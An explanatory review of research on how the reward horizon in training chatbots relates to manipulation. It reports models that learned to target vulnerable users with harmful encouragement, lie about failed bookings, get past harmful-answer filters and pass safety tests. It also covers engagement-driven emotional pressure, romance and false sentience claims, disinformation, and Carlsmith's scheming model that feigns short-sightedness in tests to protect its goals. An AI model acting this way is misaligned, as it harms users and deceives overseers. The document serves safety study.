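In each round, a language model playing the user rated every answer from 1 to 10. A two-turn conversation's score was the average of its ratings, so the first answer also got credit for the second rating. The training treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, making answers from the first group more likely and answers from the second less likely.

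At first, all the users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded the model for encouraging their habits. Because this was unrealistic, Williams and colleagues mixed them with users who rewarded sound advice. Each user's profile included character traits, such as being gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and to treat the others appropriately.

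These conversations had one turn, so the model received no credit for anything the user did later. One-step training can therefore produce targeted manipulation if the people giving feedback reward it. Paid raters are harder to target this way, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

The advice conversations come closer to the harm that critics of long horizons expect. A user asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling, and decided after the first answer. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their rating of the next answer. The model learned to make users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic. They also didn't train a version without credit for the second rating, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from the longer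 horizon.

They tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. But training was unstable at that length, and they concluded that their method didn't optimise well enough over so many steps. They still expected manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improved.

A longer conversation also helped the model identify which users rewarded harmful answers. In further tests, half of the users did so, and the model no longer received user profiles. When the opening messages gave only faint hints about which group a user belonged to, the model struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but had no trouble in two. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to learn about users by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% of those with other users.

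Prompts in one-step training can include earlier turns, so a long conversation can make it easier for the model to target a user even when the reward covers only the next answer.

Deployed chatbots also seem to respond differently to vulnerable users. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) estimated the response policies of several chatbots from real conversations. In exploratory comparisons, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of users at high psychological risk, and the companion app Replika gave more advice to users who were strongly attached to it. Neither difference is necessarily harmful, and the study didn't test whether training on user feedback caused them.

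### Why the safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The first was to mix in standard safety data. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour didn't fall much. The model's scores on safety tests did improve, so a developer relying on those tests could have thought the safeguard had worked.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful answers before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter could stop the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. This is harder for a filter to detect, because the question might be sensible in another conversation.

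In the therapy-like and political conversations, the filter recognised harmful answers well, but the model still learned to give them after training only on borderline cases that the filter let through. In its written reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so the reasoning was of little help.

The trained models often did no worse than the original on existing tests for flattery and toxicity. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the difference between the trained and original models' scores disappeared. Tests with average users are unlikely to reveal behaviour that appears only with a few users.

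These were small models from 2024, and because the users were simulated, we can't tell from the results how common such behaviour would be in practice. Williams and colleagues also found large increases in harmful behaviour with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The incentive doesn't depend on the size of the model, and a more capable model could be better at working out which users to target.

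### Engagement, retention and sales

Some companies optimise for what users do after an answer. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this in an app where people chat with fictional friends, mentors and other characters. The company trained a reward model to predict whether a user would send at least a set number of further messages after an answer. The chatbot then wrote four possible answers each time, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

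The reward therefore depended on later messages, although the team used it to select answers and didn't retrain the chatbot. They tried looking K = 1, 2, 4 and 8 messages ahead. Going from one to two made conversations longer, but looking further ahead didn't help. In a separate 30-day test, they compared chatbots whose reward models made different predictions with one that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
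|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A reward that predicted an immediate reaction, whether the user would ask for a different answer, increased retention about twice as much as one that predicted whether the conversation would continue. This ratio is rough because each figure had an uncertainty of about 4.5 percentage points. Still, a reward that predicts events further ahead isn't necessarily a better guide to a distant goal.

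Irvine and colleagues didn't measure harm. Their retention metric doesn't distinguish users who enjoy the app from those who would like to stop using it but can't. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful actions happened on platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. They suggest such training could have contributed, but they couldn't test this.

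Meta optimised for an immediate reaction instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model partly on a prediction of whether an answer would receive a heart emoji. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one, but users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. The team kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied the weight on hearts.

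In live tests, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. The model became more positive and "bubbly". Its helpfulness score fell more at the higher weight, and its safety score fell by a similar amount at both weights. Training too strongly for hearts led the model to add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to its answers, probably because users often send a heart to end a conversation warmly.

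A reward for longer conversations would give an assistant an incentive to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment on chatbots that respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure. The paper notes that angry users may write more messages to complain, though probably only for a short time. A measure of engagement over the next few messages would count those complaints as success. A longer horizon could improve the signal if the same users stayed away the next day.

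Chat logs suggest that a reward for length might also encourage chatbots to express romantic interest or claim to be sentient. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also predicted longer conversations. Users who are already attached may both invite romance and stay longer, so this doesn't show that such messages keep people talking. But a reward model trained on logs, as Chai's was, could give romantic answers high scores either way.

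Sales and votes can also reward dishonesty. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated audiences.

| Goal | Gain | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media engagement | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation |

El and Zou measured what happens when models optimise for an audience's approval. Disinformation increased even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The figure for disinformation is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how common disinformation was. The headline results also don't compare short horizons with long ones.

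Showing a model its reward may make matters worse. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained models on harmless money tasks in an artificial environment with a visible payoff. The models learned to pursue that payoff at the expense of the real task. When the display showed a reward for an unsafe action, they stopped taking the safe action they otherwise always took. They went back to it when the display was hidden. A revenue figure shown to a sales agent could be such a display.

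None of these studies isolates the effect of a longer reward horizon on manipulation. *LH-Deception* (2025) notes that concerns about deception over long interactions were largely untested. It simulates tasks that each depend on earlier ones, so that researchers can track how deception develops. Researchers could use such a simulation to compare models trained with different reward horizons, but its length doesn't indicate the horizon a model was trained with.

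### Whether hindsight conflicts with MONA

In RLHS, Liang and colleagues want raters to know what followed an answer, whereas MONA, by Farquhar and colleagues, excludes observed outcomes from the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for flattery but warn that hindsight can bring back multi-step reward hacking. For future systems more capable than people, they think it is safer to keep outcomes out of the approval and find other ways to help overseers recognise flattery.

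The two methods conflict as general rules, but how much this matters depends on whether the assistant can influence the outcome raters see. The chatbot in the shop can't change a television's resolution, so the simulated outcome is a useful check on its claim about the resolution. In MONA's loan experiment, by contrast, the outcome was the decision of a model that had read the agent's summary, and the agent learned to sway that decision.

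In RLHS, the chatbot can't directly influence the simulator that works out the result of a purchase, because that simulator has no access to the conversation. But the simulated customer reads the chatbot's answer before deciding what to buy, so the chatbot can still gain by steering the customer towards a purchase whose faults won't be discovered, as with the dishwasher. RLHS is most like the method in Farquhar and colleagues' ranking of approval methods in which the overseer finishes the task in a simulator. That method prevents hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but not hacks that the overseer might complete without noticing.

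The theory behind RLHS also treats the user's preferences as fixed. Suppose a chatbot sells someone a television without 8K resolution and persuades them that they never needed 8K. The customer will learn from the simulator that the feature is missing, but may no longer mind and may still give a high rating. This problem is minor for televisions but more serious for a companion app or an assistant that discusses politics, where changing what the user wants may itself be the harm.

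MONA would not have prevented the false claim about 8K resolution if the misled customer had supplied the approval, because the assistant can make the claim in a single answer and the customer would have approved of it. A rater who had the list of features could reject the claim without observing any outcome, which would satisfy both sides. This works whenever the relevant facts are available before the user acts.

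When they aren't, developers have to choose between two imperfect signals. The answer can influence a forecast, while an observed outcome can reward a strategy that nobody understands. Hindsight seems better for short, factual advice whose results are easy to verify. The case for MONA is stronger when an agent takes many steps and can affect the evidence that its overseers will later use.

Simulations can cover effects far beyond a single purchase. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) projected how advice might spread through society, and improved results by more than 20% on a set of 100 scenarios involving indirect harm. Raters could use such a simulation to notice effects they would otherwise miss. But because it has to predict the behaviour of many people, it can be wrong in more ways, and a model could exploit those errors if the simulation's results were used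 as a reward.

### Varying the horizon and the signal separately

The evidence supports treating horizon length and signal quality as separate variables. An invented example shows how they can interact. A customer rates a chatbot from −1 to 1 when buying a television and again after it arrives. An honest answer earns 0.5 and then 0.6. A false claim earns 0.9 and then −0.8 once the customer discovers the truth.

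If only the first rating counts, the false claim scores higher than the honest answer, 0.9 to 0.5. If both ratings count in full, the honest answer scores higher, 1.1 to 0.1. But suppose the chatbot can use a second message to convince the customer that the missing feature makes no difference, which raises the later rating from −0.8 to 0.4. The false claim then scores higher again, 1.3 to 1.1. With the longer horizon, the lie is rewarded only if the chatbot follows it with this persuasion. If an informed rater gave the false claim a first rating of −1, the honest answer would score higher with either horizon.

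Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon and the accuracy of approval separately in their camera game, but that game involves no conversation. A similar experiment with assistants would train twelve copies of one model, three at each reward horizon of one, two, five and ten turns. At each horizon, one copy would learn from users' ratings, another from ratings by people who knew the relevant facts but not the outcome, and a third from ratings given after a simulated outcome. Every conversation would last up to ten turns, so that a longer reward horizon didn't also give the model more chances to learn about the user.

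The horizons should end at a fixed turn, because a discount factor above 0 shrinks later rewards without removing them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest counting the next few rewards in full and ignoring all later ones. Some indirect effects remain. With a two-turn horizon, the next answer is partly optimised for the turn after it, which can change the present answer's reward. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be less dangerous than direct optimisation, but hard to predict.

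The experiment would also need a harmless task that requires planning, such as asking early for a detail that becomes useful only five turns later. If the copy with a ten-turn horizon failed to learn the task, its failure to learn manipulation would be little evidence of safety. Williams and colleagues' unstable ten-step runs had this problem.

The final test should measure whether claims were true and whether users made good decisions, using facts the assistant couldn't alter. It should also include many more vulnerable users than a random sample would. If they make up 2% of users, 1,000 random conversations include only about 20 of them. If half of those 20 were harmed, the estimated harm rate would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, compared with 3 for a group of 1,000.

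If harm increased with the horizon under users' own ratings but not under those of better-informed raters, developers could include later turns in the reward more safely once they had improved the ratings. If harm increased under both, that would mean a short horizon offers some protection that better-informed raters can't replace.

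## Does one-step training produce a short-sighted model?

One-step training gives an assistant no credit for anything that happens after its answer, but the assistant may still look beyond that answer. People who call a model short-sighted can mean that its training rewards stopped early (a short training horizon), that it can't work out what will happen later (a lack of foresight), or that it wouldn't give up anything now for the sake of a later outcome (a lack of concern for later outcomes). Developers choose the training horizon, but they have to examine the finished model to find out about its foresight and its concern for later outcomes.

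A model can anticipate the future without aiming to influence it. Suppose a user asks for a plan to pay off a debt in three years. A good plan allows for interest, holidays and the risk of losing a job, so the model has to account for events years ahead. But it could write the plan only to earn a high rating today, and it might write the same plan if told that the user would never follow it.

### Different reasons for the same answer

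Ngo also concluded in 2020, from the equivalence between approval and far-sighted reward, that myopic training need not lead to "myopic cognition", meaning thinking that ignores long-term consequences. If the score at γ = 0 already includes the later rewards, thinking several steps ahead helps an agent find the best action as much as it would in far-sighted training. Shah accepted this conclusion.

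The argument assumes that the score accounts for a response's later effects. If it didn't, thinking ahead wouldn't raise the score, but it wouldn't necessarily lower the score either. Training might then put little pressure on a model to lose any ability to think ahead that it already had.

In the Georgia example, suppose raters think ahead and give the clarifying question 0.7 and answering at once 0.6. One-step training then teaches the assistant to ask. The assistant may have learned a simple rule, such as asking whenever a place name is ambiguous. It may instead predict what raters will think of each response. Or it may have the goal of getting the user the right figure, and ask because asking helps. All three versions ask the question and get 0.7, so we can't tell from the reward which one training produced.

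The three assistants would behave differently in other situations. If the user had no time to reply, the assistant with the simple rule might still ask, while the other two could give both populations at once. If a wrong figure would score as well as the right one, only the assistant that wanted the user to have the right figure would have a reason to look it up.

### How far a goal can reach

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes the length of an episode from how far ahead a model's goals extend. He defines an episode as the period after an action when the action's consequences can still influence the updates to the model. If training runs from January to the end of June, nothing that happens in July can influence it, so no episode can be longer than six months, and most are much shorter.

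Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It could learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible within ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. The two goals earn the same reward as long as they lead to the same actions in training. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about what happens in a trillion years.

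He gives arguments for and against expecting such goals. A natural goal often has no time limit. A model that learns to solve mathematics problems may learn the goal "solve this problem", which still applies after the five minutes allowed for the problem are over. On the other hand, training penalises a long-term goal whenever it reduces reward in the present episode. If the model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it would score badly, and training would make such letters rarer.

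How well this correction works depends on how often training presents a choice between present and later reward. Developers can create such choices on purpose. For instance, they can offer the model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and train it to refuse. Carlsmith thinks this can work well if the model doesn't yet understand that it is in training. Once it does, a model with a long-term goal might refuse the exchange to prevent training from changing that goal. He wrote in 2023 that no example of this kind of strategy had arisen naturally, but researchers have since reported models that considered, in their written reasoning, how an answer would affect later training.

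It isn't obvious what a short-term goal would be for an assistant. Carlsmith points out that a model may track time in tokens or steps instead of hours. A user can reply within seconds or return to the same conversation a month later, so an assistant whose goals cover only "this conversation" could still have goals about events a month away.

### Foresight from predicting text

Language models acquire some foresight in pretraining, before any reward training begins. They are trained to predict only the next token of existing text, but considering what might come later can help them predict it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on the different meanings of short-sightedness, illustrates this with chess. To predict a strong player's next move, it helps to work out how the opponent could reply and what the player would do then. Much other text also comes from people who plan. The opening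 offer in a negotiation depends on the price the seller hopes to get, so a model that can infer that price will predict the offer better.

The design of most language models also encourages foresight. When a model processes a word, it stores intermediate results that it can reuse at later words. Training adjusts those results to help predict the next word and all the later ones. For example, after reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is".

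The essay describes an informal experiment that blocked this effect. It compared four ordinary models with four in which earlier computations got no credit for helping with later words. The models ranged from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking the credit did little harm to the smallest model, but the harm grew with size. The essay gives no figures and warns against treating the result as strong evidence.

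Pretraining still differs from planning because the text already exists, so a prediction can't change what comes next. If a model predicted an early confession in a mystery novel to make the rest easier to predict, the novel in the training data would continue unchanged, and the model would only lose accuracy. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for predicting how a text will continue, but not for steering it toward something easier to predict, a property the essay calls consequence-blindness.

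Ambitious goals can still appear in a consequence-blind model's output, because many of the people in its training text have such goals. A model that predicts an ambitious politician well will write the politician's schemes. The essay argues that these schemes serve the character and not the model. That distinction is less reassuring for an assistant, which is itself a character the model has learned to write and which may be able to send emails and run programs. Consequence-blindness also weakens when models train on text that they or similar models have written, because their outputs then affect their later training data.

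### Rhymes chosen in advance

Some researchers have looked for foresight inside models instead of inferring it from the training method. Rhyming verse is a good test because a poet who starts a line without a rhyme in mind may have trouble ending it. In 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". As Maar, Paperno and colleagues recount in *What's the plan?* (2026), the researchers found activity inside the model that represented "rabbit" before it began writing the second line. When they suppressed that activity, the model often ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

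Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so this result alone doesn't show where the ability came from. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, nearly all both before and after instruction tuning. They calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between first lines ending in one rhyme and first lines ending in another. Adding this difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line made it end the second line with the other rhyme, and often changed the earlier words in that line.

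They also checked whether the words leading up to the rhyme had prepared for it. They removed the first line and the final word, and had the model complete what was left. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words were already leading towards it. The effect was generally stronger after tuning, but untuned models showed it too, so this kind of foresight doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, whatever the horizon.

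Other studies found less planning, partly because they required stronger evidence. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text before it. In one test, models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and suppressing its representation of the later noun lowered its accuracy.

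Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme that the larger Qwen-3 models produced in couplets, but the words before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words did. The models seemed to represent the required sound without using it to select the earlier words in the line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters from three families. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could detect information about the coming rhyme in the model's activity at the line break. However, replacing that activity with activity from a different poem changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it worked up to 63% of the time. The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. A researcher who had used only the classifier would have wrongly concluded that several models were using a plan.

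The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, so all this evidence concerns foresight within one short answer. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's classifiers couldn't predict a word eight tokens ahead better than guessing from word frequencies. The experiments also don't test concern for later outcomes, since the models gave up nothing by preparing for a rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason reinforcement learning might strengthen foresight. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still gets the correct "an" from the text before it has to predict the next word. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake. The same is true of one-step training, because the model writes the whole answer itself. One-step training could therefore make a model better at thinking ahead within an answer while giving it no credit for anything that happens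 after the answer.

### Raters who care about the long term

Raters can also teach a model to consider effects long after the conversation. If someone asks for help building a bomb, a rater should prefer a refusal even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years. The model gets the reward immediately, but the reward depends on what the rater expects to happen much later.

Carlsmith discusses a company that rewards a model for decisions that seem likely to raise its long-term profit. The model could learn to pursue either the rater's approval or long-term profit. If the rater judges well, both goals lead to the same decisions. In that case, short episodes can produce a model with a long-term goal, and the company may even want this.

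Carlsmith still says that such a goal extends beyond the episode, because the updates depend on forecast profit, not actual profit. Whether the model pursues profit or approval matters for safety, because a model that pursues profit may do so in ways the rater never considered, while one that pursues approval has no reason to do anything for the company's profit once it has its rating. Keeping observed outcomes out of the reward, as MONA does, removes the training incentive to influence later rewards, but it doesn't determine which goal the model learns.

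### Selection outside the training loop

Developers can also reward later effects by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that can improve their results by changing the data they will face later. A news recommender, for example, can get better at predicting clicks by learning about its readers or by making them more predictable. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests to find out which learning methods pick up the second strategy when they are supposed to consider only the present step.

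One test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. At each step, it cooperates or defects without seeing its earlier actions. Its reward depends on its current action and the previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1, so it increases total discounted reward if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0 the agent should defect, and an agent that keeps cooperating fails the test because it is giving up present reward for later reward.

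Agents that learned by plain REINFORCE at γ = 0 passed the test almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents learned to cooperate, even though their own learning rule still had γ = 0 and the rewards hadn't changed. This happened especially in large populations with frequent copying.

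The averages explain why. An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability p earns, per step,

p − 0.5p − 0.5 = (p − 1) / 2

The first term is the benefit of the agent's cooperation at the previous step, and the second is the penalty for cooperating now. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Each agent's own updates lower p because they compare the two actions at a single step. Copying the best performers raises p because it compares whole agents, and an agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before. Copying had this effect even when it took place after every step.

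Q-learning can fail without any copying. It keeps a running average of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If cooperation and defection had been equally common at the previous step, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a Q-learner mostly repeats its last action, so its average for cooperation comes mostly from steps that follow cooperation (reward 0), and its average for defection mostly from steps that follow defection (reward −0.5). This can give cooperation the higher average. In three of five runs with the discount factor γ set to 0, the agent went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Setting γ to 0 is therefore not always enough to make a learner ignore later rewards.

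The other test is a prediction task with two random numbers that both average 0, so the best forecast for each is 0. If the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it removes an expected squared error of 1 at the next step if the other number normally has a variance of 1. Ordinary training passed this test too, but population-based training often failed it.

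Krueger and colleagues proposed moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that another learner gets the benefit of each sacrifice. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, though some agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and copying was very frequent. Moving the learners didn't work well in a more complex simulation of a news recommender. Population-based training made that recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, it changed them more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the effect.

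Ordinary RLHF resembles the agents that passed, because its updates compare only answers to the same prompt. The risk appears when a developer releases several versions of an assistant, keeps the one that users rate best after a month, and trains the next generation from it. A version that made users dependent could win this comparison, even though no training update rewarded an answer for leading to later use.

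Carlsmith expects selection of this kind to be much weaker than training itself. Choosing the best of eight finished versions is a single decision, while training adjusts a model many thousands of times. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma also had only one adjustable number each, which makes them easy to select. Krueger and colleagues showed that the effect is possible, but a developer can't use their tests to estimate how large it would be in an assistant.

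### What long tasks can show

In 2026, agents complete software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. A model that ignored everything beyond its next action would presumably fail at most of them, so this success is some evidence of foresight. The evidence is limited because an agent can write down a plan at the start and then follow it. Each later step then requires only a sensible next action, given the plan and the latest results.

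Behavior on long tasks is weaker evidence of concern for later outcomes. An agent that spends an hour writing tests before it fixes a bug seems to be giving up quick progress for a better result, but it may just have learned that good programmers write tests first.

We also can't credit one-step training with this performance, because most leading models have had multi-step agent training too. Open models allow better comparisons. Chen and colleagues rewarded their programming models only for the next program, yet the models kept improving over more attempts than they had trained on. A one-step reward can therefore make a model better at a long task, at least when mistakes are easy to correct.

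*Iterative Policy Optimization* and the REFUEL experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the horizon. Each compared copies of one model trained with and without credit for later turns. The copies trained with it generally did better, so the horizon affected what the models learned to do. But a negotiator that asks about the other side's priorities may have learned a useful habit without learning a general tendency to pursue later reward. The tests also used the same kinds of conversation as the training. And the starting models had already been through their developers' post-training, so even the copies trained without credit for later turns (γ = 0) weren't shaped by one-step training alone.

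### Giving up reward now for more later

Researchers could settle the question by taking models that differ only in their reward horizon and testing them on choices between present and later reward. Suppose one answer earns a reward of 0.8 now and leads to 0.2 in the next turn, while another earns 0.5 now and leads to 0.9. A model that maximizes only the present reward would choose the first answer, while one that maximizes the total over both turns would choose the second, which totals 1.4 rather than 1.0.

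The choices would have to come from tasks the models hadn't trained on, because otherwise the test would only measure habits. Researchers would also need to ask each model separately what would happen in the next turn after each answer. If a model chose the 0.8 but couldn't predict the consequences, it would lack foresight, and its choice wouldn't show whether it cared about them. The instructions shouldn't ask for the highest total, because a model could then choose the 0.5 just to follow them.

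The starting model should take the same test before any of this training. If it already gives up present reward for later reward, and the one-step copies do so just as often, then the concern for later reward came from earlier training and the one-step reward did not remove it. If the one-step copies predict later rewards correctly but stop acting on those predictions, while copies trained with longer horizons continue to act on them, that would be good evidence that the training horizon limits concern for later rewards but not the ability to predict them.

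Each horizon would need many training runs, because the Q-learners passed in some runs and failed in others. If one run in five produced a model that gave up present reward, five runs would produce no such model about a third of the time. With 14 runs, that chance falls below 5%. The researchers would also have to keep every run, because picking the best ones would add the kind of selection that made the agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate.

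A capable model might recognise the test and choose the 0.8 to appear short-sighted, as in Carlsmith's example of the refused exchange. The methods from the rhyming studies could help detect this. If researchers found where a model represents the next turn's reward, they could change that value and see whether the model's choice changed too. So far, such methods have worked on words planned a few tokens ahead, and finding a representation of a reward in a later turn would be much harder.
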